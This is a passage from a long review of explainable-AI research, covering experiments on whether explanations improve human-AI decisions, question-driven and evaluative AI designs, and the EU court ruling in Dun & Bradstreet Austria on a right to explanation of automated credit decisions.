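The gains of 0.10 and 0.08 appear to be measured against people who saw the AI's answer alone. Measured against people who saw only the review, they would be about 0.21 and 0.19. So the random heat maps seem to have added 0.07 on top of the benefit of the AI's answer.

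The heat maps probably helped by making people agree with the AI more often. Lai and Tan found that people followed its answer 73.4% of the time with random heat maps and 78.7% of the time with real ones. Since the AI was right far more often than the participants, more agreement meant more right answers. Someone who accepted 78.7% of the AI's answers at random would be right 71% of the time, and people with real heat maps were right 72.5% of the time. These figures imply that people with real heat maps accepted roughly 79% of the AI's right answers and 74% of its wrong ones. Telling people how accurate the AI was worked slightly better than showing them a heat map, and even falsely telling them it was 50% accurate worked better than showing its answer alone.

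The behavioural value therefore shows whether decisions improved but not why. To test whether an explanation's content made the difference, an experiment needs an empty explanation as a control, as in the chess study. Compared with random heat maps, the real heat maps had a behavioural value of only about 0.03 and the examples about 0.01.

The other reanalysis used the experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Explanations added almost nothing, as researchers could have expected from the potential complementary value. Most people can tell from a beer review whether the writer liked the beer, so their own judgments already contain most of what the text reveals. With the hotel reviews, by contrast, people were barely better than chance, while a simple count of weighted words was right 87% of the time, so people were clearly missing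 a lot of the information in the text.

The theory predicts this contrast, but the test is weak because it covers only two experiments, whose results were already known. The ceilings are also approximate. Nearly every review is unique, so a perfect reasoner fitted to the data could memorise the answers. Guo, Ustun and Hullman avoid this by grouping similar reviews and checking that the score holds on data they had set aside. But they acknowledge that people who see more than the groupings could beat the resulting benchmark, and the participants had read the full reviews. For the hotel study, they also had to regenerate the explanations from the published instructions because the dataset didn't include the originals.

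### Highlighting what people miss

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a hypothesis stated in advance, using an explanation designed around the same idea. Ordinary SHAP divides a model's prediction among the features. Their version, ILIV-SHAP, divides up how much the prediction could improve the decisions of someone who already had people's own judgments, and highlights the features that contribute most to that improvement.

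In a preregistered experiment, 421 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI's help. They saw six features of each house, but the researchers had relabelled the year of remodelling and a quality rating as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used all six features, so it could draw on information that people couldn't interpret. The other used only the four that people could understand. Noise in the first AI's data kept the two about equally accurate.

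With the first AI, people's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points when they saw no explanation, 5.88 when they saw SHAP scores, and 6.94 when they also saw the new highlights. SHAP scores alone didn't help, and adding the highlights reduced error by about one more point. No group saw random highlights, so some of that gain could be a placebo effect.

The results for the second AI are less encouraging. Error fell by 5.31 points with highlights, compared with an average of 5.96 across all three groups. The other two groups must have averaged about 6.3, so highlights seem to have reduced the improvement by roughly a point when the AI had less to add. This makes a pure placebo effect less likely, but it also means that a designer would need to know how much the AI can add before using the method. Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept in which they deliberately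 gave the AI an advantage.

The calculation may be more useful for diagnosis. Guo and colleagues also analysed judgments from 5,524 people about whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. The judgments people made with the AI's help contained only about 30%, so they left most of the value in its predictions unused. The analysis also suggests what an explanation could point out, since information about flickering faces could have improved people's judgments more than it could have improved the AI's predictions.

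### Must an explanation let people check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose a simpler rule. They argue that explanations produce human-AI synergy only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's advice. Their main example is a maze. The AI says that there is a path from the entrance to the exit, and someone has to decide whether that's true. Without an explanation, she has to trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it quickly and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are like this, with answers that are slow to find but fast to check. (The check works in only one direction here, because a bad path doesn't prove that there is no good one.)

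The type of explanation matters less than whether checking it settles the question. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source can settle where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise for a film's special effects can't settle whether a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. For a single decision, it also matters less whether the explanation is faithful to how the AI reached its answer. A valid path through the maze is just as useful if the AI found its answer another way and drew the path afterward.

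Fok and Weld classify 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer, and people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21, the explanations didn't allow verification, and the combination didn't outperform both. In the other three, two of which come from Bansal and colleagues, the combination did outperform both without verification, but it did as well when people weren't shown the explanations. The pattern is consistent, but it would be more convincing if someone had classified the explanations before the results were known. Verifiability is also a matter of degree, which makes exceptions easier to explain away.

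Fok and Weld do make some predictions that could fail. Suppose the AI has to say which of three exits has the shortest path. They expect that drawing only the path to the chosen exit won't produce synergy, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit will.

They give two reasons why other explanations rarely help people catch mistakes. First, an AI's answer can be wrong even if its reason sounds sensible, or right even if its reason is bad. Second, someone who spots a bad reason still has to solve the problem from scratch. Forecasts are even harder to check, because nothing in a loan application, for example, can prove that the applicant will repay.

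Guo, Ustun and Hullman object that an explanation can help without directly containing information about the state, if it fits with what the person already knows and corrects something she does badly. In the biopsy example, a heat map over the dark patch doesn't verify the diagnosis, because 30% of patients with a patch are healthy. But if a doctor had been overlooking patches, the heat map raises her score from 0.5 to 0.6.

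The objection is right, but it doesn't refute the claim about synergy. A model that read the scan would also score 0.6 by itself, so the doctor has only matched it. To do better, she would need information that the model lacks, such as what the patient tells her about his symptoms. The maze fits both accounts. The AI computes the path from the maze, so a perfect reasoner gains nothing from being shown the path, but a person no longer has to search for it. Verifiability seems the better guide for anyone hoping that explanations will produce synergy, and decision theory for anyone content with smaller improvements.

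The two sides agree on how to judge reliance on AI. Researchers often count it as over-reliance whenever someone follows advice that turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the lender should have followed the advice in one case and not the other, but the lender had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the AI was likely to do better than the person, given what was known at the time. The rational benchmark likewise uses only information available before the decision.

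### Replacing the perfect reasoner with a trained one

A perfect reasoner makes no use of an explanation computed from inputs she already has, so she can't help researchers choose between methods. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, had earlier used a less capable substitute, a machine learning model that has to learn the task from examples. The procedure has three steps:

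1. Put together what each participant in a user study would see, including the explanation, and the right answer to the question she would face.
2. Train a model, which they call an agent, to predict the answer from that material.
3. Test the agent on new cases, and repeat the process for each explanation method.

They compared agents with people on several questions. In one, participants saw the measurements of a piece of furniture and the price a model had set for it, and had to say whether the price would rise if the item were longer. In another, they looked at plots of a model's behaviour and had to say whether its data contained the false ages that Kaur and colleagues had planted. For each explanation method, 20 participants practised on 15 cases with feedback before the test. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

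| Explanation | Furniture: agent | Furniture: people | False ages: agent | False ages: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Generalised additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents correctly identified which methods helped people, and these differed between the tasks. Only LIME helped with the furniture task, while SHAP and the additive model helped with the false ages. The furniture result fits the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP scores can fail to show how a model responds to a change.

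The agents' performance was a poor guide to how well people would do. An agent with LIME was almost perfect, while people with LIME were wrong nearly a third of the time. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend using agents only to screen explanations before a user study, and warn against relying on small differences between agents. Screening could also miss good explanations, since people still learn some things more easily than machines do. The researchers had also simplified the furniture task to two measurements, because people in pilot studies struggled with three or more.

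Their experiment also shows a limit of the proof about perfect reasoners. The proof assumes a single model whose behaviour the reasoner already knows, but the furniture question was about the model rather than the world, and each item came from a different model. Even a perfect reasoner could learn something from LIME, because the measurements and price alone don't show how that model works. The proof therefore applies better to doctors and loan officers than to developers investigating an unfamiliar model.

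*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) defines each purpose of an explanation by a change in some score. An explanation meant to improve a model succeeds if an engineer who uses it ends up with a better model, and one meant to help people rely on AI succeeds if the person and the AI decide better together. The paper proposes using multimodal language models, which can process images as well as text, as stand-ins for people. Researchers would first need evidence that these stand-ins respond to explanations as people do, as they would for the virtual participants in the manifesto by Longo and colleagues.

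### Where the calculation stops working

The benchmark requires data that includes the right answer for each case. In practice, whether that answer is known often depends on the decision. A hospital finds out whether a patient had the disease only if it does the biopsy. Guo, Ustun and Hullman avoid this problem in their medical analysis by using chest X-rays and treating the results of blood tests for heart problems as the right answers. They also had to use a set of rules to infer the radiologists' decisions from written reports. They accept that past data may be a poor guide to some choices, such as which unusual start-up to fund.

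Someone also has to choose the scores, which can greatly affect the result. If leaving a patient alone scored 0.4 instead of 0.5, the scan would be worth 0.15. If it scored 0.7 or more, the scan would be worth nothing, because the doctor would never order a biopsy. Doctors may reasonably disagree about such numbers, or use different ones for younger and older patients. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest repeating the calculation for a family of scoring rules and taking the worst case. If every possible rule were included, the scan's worst-case value would be zero, so the hospital would have to limit the range to scores that someone might defend.

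Many researchers want explanations to improve understanding, which isn't the same as improving a decision. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), for example, tested with 200 people whether an explanation's correctness affects how well they understand an AI's decisions. Researchers can turn understanding into a decision problem by scoring people's guesses about what the model will do. Guo, Ustun and Hullman similarly consider scoring developers either on identifying the concepts a model has learned or on using that knowledge to improve the model. They call both valid but find improving the model the more compelling demonstration of value. That is reasonable for a developer, but a scientist studying what the network has learned may have no further decision in mind.

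An explanation can give people a reason to question how decisions are scored. A reader of Hullman's post imagined a loan officer who learns that an AI rejected an applicant because being trans made her job less secure. The officer might approve the loan anyway. If the score only measures repayment, the explanation has made the decision worse by that score, though many people would think the officer was right. Hullman replied that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem is mistaken. She added that many papers on explainable AI fail to state clear goals even when the problem suits optimisation.

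The method is least suited to people who want to contest a decision. In principle, the applicant's choice would be whether to appeal, and the unknown state would be whether the refusal was lawful. But a court might have to decide whether it was lawful, and few lenders could supply a large set of refusals that courts had already ruled on. The calculation also gives no value to an explanation that wouldn't change what the applicant does, though she may be entitled to know why the bank refused her even if she doesn't intend to appeal.

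## Starting from the question a person asks

The refused applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, started from questions like hers. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He focused on everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened, rather than scientific explanations of general laws. Other researchers have since based design methods and experiments on this idea, with mixed results.

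### What a list of scores leaves out

Miller's first finding is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. In the earlier SHAP example, the applicant's income accounted for over 40% of her shortfall. Suppose a colleague on the same salary got the loan, and she asks why the bank refused her and not him. Income can't be part of the answer, despite its high score. If she is comparing herself with last year, when the bank accepted her, the answer may be the two payments she has missed since. SHAP compares her with the average applicant, whom she probably didn't have in mind.

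According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), people ask such questions when something surprises them. The answers are also easier to give because, as Miller and colleagues point out, the bank only needs to know how the two cases differ and can leave out every cause they share.

People also typically explain an event by naming only one or two of its causes, and they favour unusual ones. The refusal has countless causes, including the 50% threshold, the bank's past losses and the applicant's decision to apply. LIME also gives a short list, but it selects features by how well they reproduce the model's output. It might therefore put the applicant's income first, though her income has been the same for years and she is more struck by a payment she missed while she was in hospital.

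Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. If the bank tells the applicant that 60% of people like her default, she will probably ask why they do. The bank may not be able to answer using the model, because a model can predict who will default without identifying the reason.

Finally, explanations are part of a conversation. Miller imagines a system that labels a picture as a spider. The user asks why the creature isn't a beetle, and the system replies that it has eight legs instead of six. The user then asks how the system counted the legs, how it knows that spiders have eight, and why it ruled out an octopus. To answer, the system has to draw on the picture, its training data and the purpose it was built for. A list of feature scores might answer the question about the beetle, but none of the others. Similarly, an applicant who hears about her missed payments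 might ask which ones, and discover that the bank recorded one by mistake.

All this is evidence about how people explain things to each other. Finding out whether AI systems that explain things the same way lead to better decisions requires separate experiments.

### A question bank, and the designers who tried it

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, turned users' needs into a list of questions. (This is Sarah Miller of IBM, not Tim Miller, who wrote the review.) They sorted existing explanation methods by what a user would see, and matched each kind to the questions it could answer, borrowing from earlier research on what people ask about software. They then added questions about data, output and performance, which gave nine types. Applied to the loan model, the types look roughly like this:

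| Type | Example | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model judge applications in general? | Feature scores for the whole model |
| Why | Why did it refuse her? | Feature scores for her case |
| Why not | Why didn't it accept her? | A counterfactual explanation |
| What if | What if she earned £35,000? | A plot of the output against income |
| How to be that | What would get her accepted? | A counterfactual explanation |
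| How to still be this | What could change without altering the refusal? | A rule that covers her case |
| Input | What data did it learn from? | A description of the data |
| Output | What should the loan officer do with a 40% estimate? | Guidance on using the output |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Accuracy figures |

Liao and colleagues took the list to 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, nearly all working on different products. In interviews, they came up with 170 questions that users had asked or might ask, 124 of which fitted one of the nine types. Of the other 46, 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere, such as a request to summarise an article. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system changes over time, how users can change it, what its terms mean, and what happened to other people who used it.

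Even a question that fits a type can get a poor answer. The designers' main complaint was about "Why not" questions. One of them, who worked on a tool for managing sales stock, said that LIME would attribute a forecast of poor sales for a pair of trousers to their boot cut, without showing whether a skinny cut would sell better. An explanation method usually can't tell which alternative the user has in mind, which is a good reason to let users specify it.

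Only three questions were about changes to the input (the "What if" type and the two "How to" types), although counterfactual explanation is an active research topic. This is weak evidence that users wouldn't want such answers, because few products offered them, and several designers saw uses for them after reading the cards.

The study has limits, most of which Liao and colleagues acknowledge. It relied on designers at one company to report what users ask, and its nine question types came largely from existing methods. In a follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), Liao, Pribić and colleagues emphasize the procedure more than the list. A product team collects its own users' questions, chooses techniques that can answer them, and evaluates the design against the same questions, so it has at least stated what its explanations are for.

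### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller later proposed a more drastic change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). A doctor mainly wants to know what is wrong with her patient, but an explanation of an AI's recommendation describes why the AI made it. Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", therefore offers evidence for and against the options a person is considering and usually makes no recommendation.

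His example is a patient with a lesion on his back that could be any of seven conditions. Under the usual design, the system might display a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and list the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence. If the doctor suspects melanoma, a more dangerous cancer, she may be able to ask why the system rejected it, but she will get only reasons against it.

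With evaluative AI, the screen highlights three likely conditions, including both cancers, without choosing among them. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma and sees the same four points in its favour, and also three against it: the lesion is asymmetric, it itches, and its colour has recently changed. She then selects melanoma, sees the points for and against it, and makes the diagnosis herself.

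Miller bases this on studies showing that experts tend to form a hunch and then test it. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything didn't do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

He intends the design for infrequent, important decisions that a person is accountable for, so it suits the doctor better than a bank processing thousands of small loans. He also accepts that people may ignore the evidence, as they often ignore explanations, and that the design will probably take more effort to use. Hiding a recommendation could never help Guo, Ustun and Hullman's perfect reasoner, so the proposal relies on real people thinking better without an answer in front of them. Highlighting three of the seven conditions also steers the doctor, which would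 do harm if the patient had one of the other four.

The evidence has to come from somewhere. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the weight of evidence, which for a hypothesis h and a feature value x is

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Suppose that half of basal cell carcinomas bleed but only a tenth of other lesions do. Bleeding multiplies the odds of basal cell carcinoma by five, so its weight is log 5, or about 1.6. If a fifth of basal cell carcinomas itch, compared with two fifths of other lesions, itching halves the odds and has a weight of −0.7. The system adds up the weights, which in this version treats the features as independent within each condition. A suppressor variable gets a weight of zero, because its values are equally likely whether or not h is true. The doctor therefore won't mistake it for evidence, but the system can't use it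 to cancel noise either. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that applies the same calculation to visual concepts in pictures of skin lesions.

### Experiments that withheld the recommendation

Le and colleagues asked 302 lay people to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. They chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

| | AI's answer and its evidence | Same evidence, answer hidden | Evidence on all three prices, no answer |
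|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between how sure people were of an answer and whether it was right. People who saw evidence on all three prices scored best and took no longer than the others. But being 50% sure of every answer would have scored 0.25, slightly better than they did.

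The AI's high error rate also favoured the new design. Compared with a recommendation, the design stopped people from agreeing with about 21% of the AI's wrong answers, but also with about 7% of its right ones. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right more than about three quarters of the time, the losses would outweigh the gains. The design also did not protect people from bad evidence. In a smaller follow-up, everyone who saw the full evidence on one house chose the price that the evidence favoured, which was wrong.

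*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from evaluative AI. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income. The evaluative group could click to see evidence for and against, and 63% of them opened it every time. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people without help and 0.17 for people who saw only a recommendation. These differences were not statistically significant, and with four cases per person the scores were bound to be noisy. The evaluative group also took longer, about 52 seconds per case versus 41 for the other two groups. The evidence they saw consisted of SHAP values, which describe the model and needn't be evidence about anyone's income, so this may have been a poor implementation of evaluative AI.

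Equal accuracy can still hide different mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while those who saw only a recommendation took 28.9. Accuracy didn't differ significantly. The researchers also measured how much evidence people required before saying yes:

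c = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

H is the share of real themes that people accepted, F is the share of false themes they accepted, and Z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A c of zero is neutral, and a positive c means people were reluctant to say yes. A recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which was not significantly different from no AI.

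Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias and warn that it could lead a forensic analyst to accuse more innocent people. That is a real danger when false accusations are the worse mistake. But people were very reluctant to say yes at baseline (1.16), and the recommendations brought them closer to neutral. That could be an improvement for a doctor screening for cancer. The difference between showing only a recommendation and showing only evidence was also just 0.10.

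All three experiments used lay people. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues tested a related idea in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) with 35 clinicians, who had to decide quickly whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A display that summarised the patient's condition didn't significantly improve their decisions (odds ratio 1.26, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.98). When the display also gave a recommendation, which was wrong a quarter of the time, the odds of a right decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI (1.21 to 2.70). The difference between the two displays wasn't significant, and neither slowed the clinicians down.

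The recommendation may account for little of the benefit. It appeared only at the end of each case, and a third of the time the clinicians had already moved on. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between right and wrong recommendations. So the experiment is poor evidence for giving recommendations, but it doesn't support withholding them either.

### Making people think before they see the advice

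A milder approach keeps the recommendation but puts a step or a wait before it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

These obstacles, known as cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Miller notes that overall performance didn't improve significantly. One possible reason is that cognitive forcing can make people reject good advice along with bad, an effect Mastrianni and colleagues report from earlier research. They also describe an experiment under time pressure in which people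 who saw the advice first answered faster and about as accurately, so in an emergency the delay might do more harm than good.

### The people around the user

Most of these experiments involve one person and one screen, but human-centred XAI considers more people. Schmid and Wrede (2022), in *What is Missing in XAI So Far?*, list developers, end users, experts in the field, people affected by decisions, organisations that deploy the system, and regulators. A refused loan applicant may never see the screen her loan officer uses, and the manager who bought the system may never have met either of them.

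Organisations also influence what people do with an explanation. Some clinicians in the trauma study worried that ignoring a recommendation could get them into legal trouble or make colleagues distrust them. A trainee surgeon said it would be harder for a junior doctor to go against the AI. At IBM, designers had to protect proprietary data and meet release schedules, and one said doctors cared most about not having their work interrupted. An online experiment with strangers can't reproduce these pressures, so an explanation that works there may fail in a hospital.

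Schmid and Wrede also want explanations to become dialogues. A good teacher watches for signs of confusion, fills in the step a pupil can't manage, and lets the pupil argue back. Research on education suggests that pupils learn more this way than by just listening. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* and note that most AI explanations are still static and that the field has no agreed definition of explainability.

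Nine years after DARPA's call for proposals, researchers were still working out how to measure whether people had understood an explanation. In spring 2025, a group met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to design experiments that others could reuse. According to the meeting's report, *Explainability in Focus* by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, one speaker had found nearly 250 proposed properties for judging XAI systems in 160 publications, and another said that few studies had been replicated. The report recommends measuring people's actual understanding of a system separately from how well they think they understand it, because users who overestimate their understanding may rely on the system too much.

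### Should machines explain things as people do?

Imitating human explanation may lead people to favor explanations that are convincing but false. Schmid and Wrede themselves write that people judge explanations by qualities such as relevance and coherence more than by logical correctness, and often don't notice when they haven't understood one. A bank that chose whichever reason satisfied applicants most could easily end up sending letters with plausible reasons that don't reflect how it made its decisions.

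Stumpf and colleagues reply that researchers should check whether an explanation is faithful to the model before testing it on people. That is the right order, although different tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results. Contrastive questions make the check easier, because the bank can rerun the model with the colleague's payment record in the applicant's file. The explanation then addresses what the applicant wants to know, using an answer that comes from the model.

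Another objection is that the findings don't carry over from one setting to the next. Le and colleagues and Kornowicz tested similar designs and got different results, and their experiments differed in too many ways to show why. Liao and colleagues would say that users' needs vary between products, so each team should ask its own users. That is good advice for a product team, but it gives researchers little to generalise from. The reusable experiments planned at Dagstuhl could help, if other groups run them.

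The most serious doubt is whether theories of human explanation suit machines. People explain each other's behaviour by beliefs and intentions, and a loan model has neither. Miller points to research suggesting that people will expect the same kind of explanation from machines anyway. That is a reason to study their expectations, but not to meet all of them. A bank can explain why its model treated two applicants differently without pretending that the model wanted anything. Philosophers also disagree about the theory itself. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks traditional theories could account for them even if they were. The paper argues that contrastive explanations are still worth pursuing because explaining one case is simpler than explaining a whole model.

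At Dagstuhl, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI suggested separating explanations from the model's own reasoning. He defined an explanation as a well-founded argument for why a conclusion is valid, even if the model reached it another way. This could work well for a doctor, who can check the argument against her patient's condition. But the refused applicant might get a sound argument for the refusal that had nothing to do with the bank's actual reasons.

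## A refused phone contract: what a court says an explanation must contain

European Union data protection law entitles some people to know how a company actually reached its decision, so a sound argument for a refusal isn't always enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, explained what this right involves in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The judges specified who an explanation is for and what that person should be able to do with it, which is more than many XAI papers do, but they did not say how to tell whether an explanation succeeds.

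### A contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. She went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the GDPR. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a protected trade secret meant it didn't have to tell her anything more. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and had given her a score that showed very good credit.

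In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled against the company. The company disclosed nothing further, yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had done enough. CK then went to court herself to have the ruling enforced. The Vienna court that heard her case appointed an expert, who said that the company had to disclose at least:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
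- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

### What the Court decided

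Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives her the right to the "meaningful information". In 2023 the Court held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

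Lawyers had argued for years about whether these articles add up to a right to an explanation. The GDPR uses the word only in a recital, part of its non-binding preamble. Wachter and colleagues denied that a binding right existed, and *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) found no general one. The CJEU held that Article 15 does give people "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions covered by Article 22. It said the right's main purpose is to let people contest these decisions, which they can't properly do without understanding the reasons for them.

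The company therefore had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. She had to be able to understand which of her data it had used. Sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation wouldn't be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that having a complicated system doesn't excuse a company from this duty. This reasoning doesn't rule out simple formulas, so a company that adds up points for six factors might be able to send the customer its scorecard.

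The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. A single counterfactual may not be enough, however, because it reveals little about the "procedure and principles" behind a score.

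The Court held that if the operator had relied on a profile other than the favourable score, the company must explain how it produced the profile the operator used.

Austrian law denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the customer may see, but she should be told something.

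### Which changes should the company report?

In Haufe and colleagues' scheme, the Court has identified an information need, but nobody has yet turned it into a formal problem. Formalizing the suggestion about changed data would take much more work, because many different changes could have led to a different result.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates counterfactuals that help someone get a better decision next time from those that help her contest the last one, as Freiesleben and König also do. In one example, an employer's model would have accepted a candidate called Kenji if he had had another year of experience. It would also have accepted him if he had been white. An algorithm that looks for the smallest change might report only the counterfactual about experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on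 the one about race even if some measure of distance ranks it as a larger change.

CK's position was similar. She could easily change only one of the expert's three examples of personal data, her address, and few people would move house for a €10 phone contract. But if she learned that the company would have passed her if she had been a man, she would have a strong reason to complain.

A company that chooses which counterfactual to send has an incentive to pick a harmless one. Requiring it to report every suspicious one is hard because features can matter in combination. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With n such features and one alternative value for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, which is 31 for five features and 1,023 for ten.

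A counterfactual may not reveal an error in a person's data. Huang and Grote imagine a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would alert her only if it mentioned that ratio, whereas a copy of her record would let her find the mistake directly. The CJEU made the same distinction, placing the right to check one's data in a different part of Article 15 from the right to an explanation.

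Other errors take expertise to recognise. In another example, a hospital's model rates a vegan called Yaojun as being at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't fit him. A counterfactual about his diet would help him only if he could work out how his diet and his disorder affect his iron levels, and how iron relates to fatigue.

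Huang and Grote would let people ask the model several questions of their own, with a case worker to help them choose. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets might avoid this problem if an authority or court ran the queries and passed on only the relevant answers. That would be expensive for a dispute about a phone contract, and Huang and Grote accept that the costs may be too high in some settings. They also warn against treating counterfactuals alone as a cheap solution.

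### How accurate must the explanation be?

The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to the process that produced the decision. They don't specify how closely a simplified account must match that process, and the usual tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results.

The Vienna court had asked whether the information given to CK must let her determine that the decision really was based on it. The CJEU replied that she has a right to check her personal data and that the company must explain the profile it actually used, but it did not say how she could verify that explanation. An authority or court could verify it when a company has to hand over protected information, but someone whose case never reaches that stage has to trust the company.

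How robust a counterfactual needs to be also depends on its use. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She saves for two years, but by then she is 34 and earns $55,000, and the model may refuse her again. The bank's statement was true when she got it, but she needed it to stay true as her other circumstances changed.

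Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual stable if there is a range around it in which the model still says yes:

f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u

Here f is the model's score, t is the threshold for approval, and l and u are the lower and upper limits for each feature. The proposed "explanation card" puts this range into words. One card, based on German credit data, advises an applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice holds only if she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing makes no difference, but a new job might.

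This clearly improves on the bare counterfactual, but the example is easy because the model is a decision tree. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that the range may be too small to be useful with a complex model, and they leave testing the cards on users to future work.

A customer contesting a past refusal has less need for a counterfactual that stays true over time than one planning to reapply. She mainly needs it to be true of the model and data the company used on the day it refused her.

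### How would anyone know that she understood?

A judge can tell from reading a letter whether it is concise and in plain language, but not whether the people who receive such letters can use them. Asking the recipients would not settle this either, since the data scientists in the census experiment were confident about plots they had misread.

Researchers could test explanations more directly against the purpose that the Court named. They could give volunteers a set of refusals with explanations, half of the refusals containing a planted error such as an outdated debt or a prohibited factor. They would then count how often people challenged the faulty refusals and the sound ones. An explanation would be useless if it led people to challenge every refusal or none. Planting the errors would also let researchers run the test without waiting for courts to rule on real cases.

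### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act adds two duties. Article 13 requires companies that build high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives the person affected a right to an explanation from the deployer.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 13 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
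| Who receives the information | The person affected | The deployer, such as a bank | The person affected |
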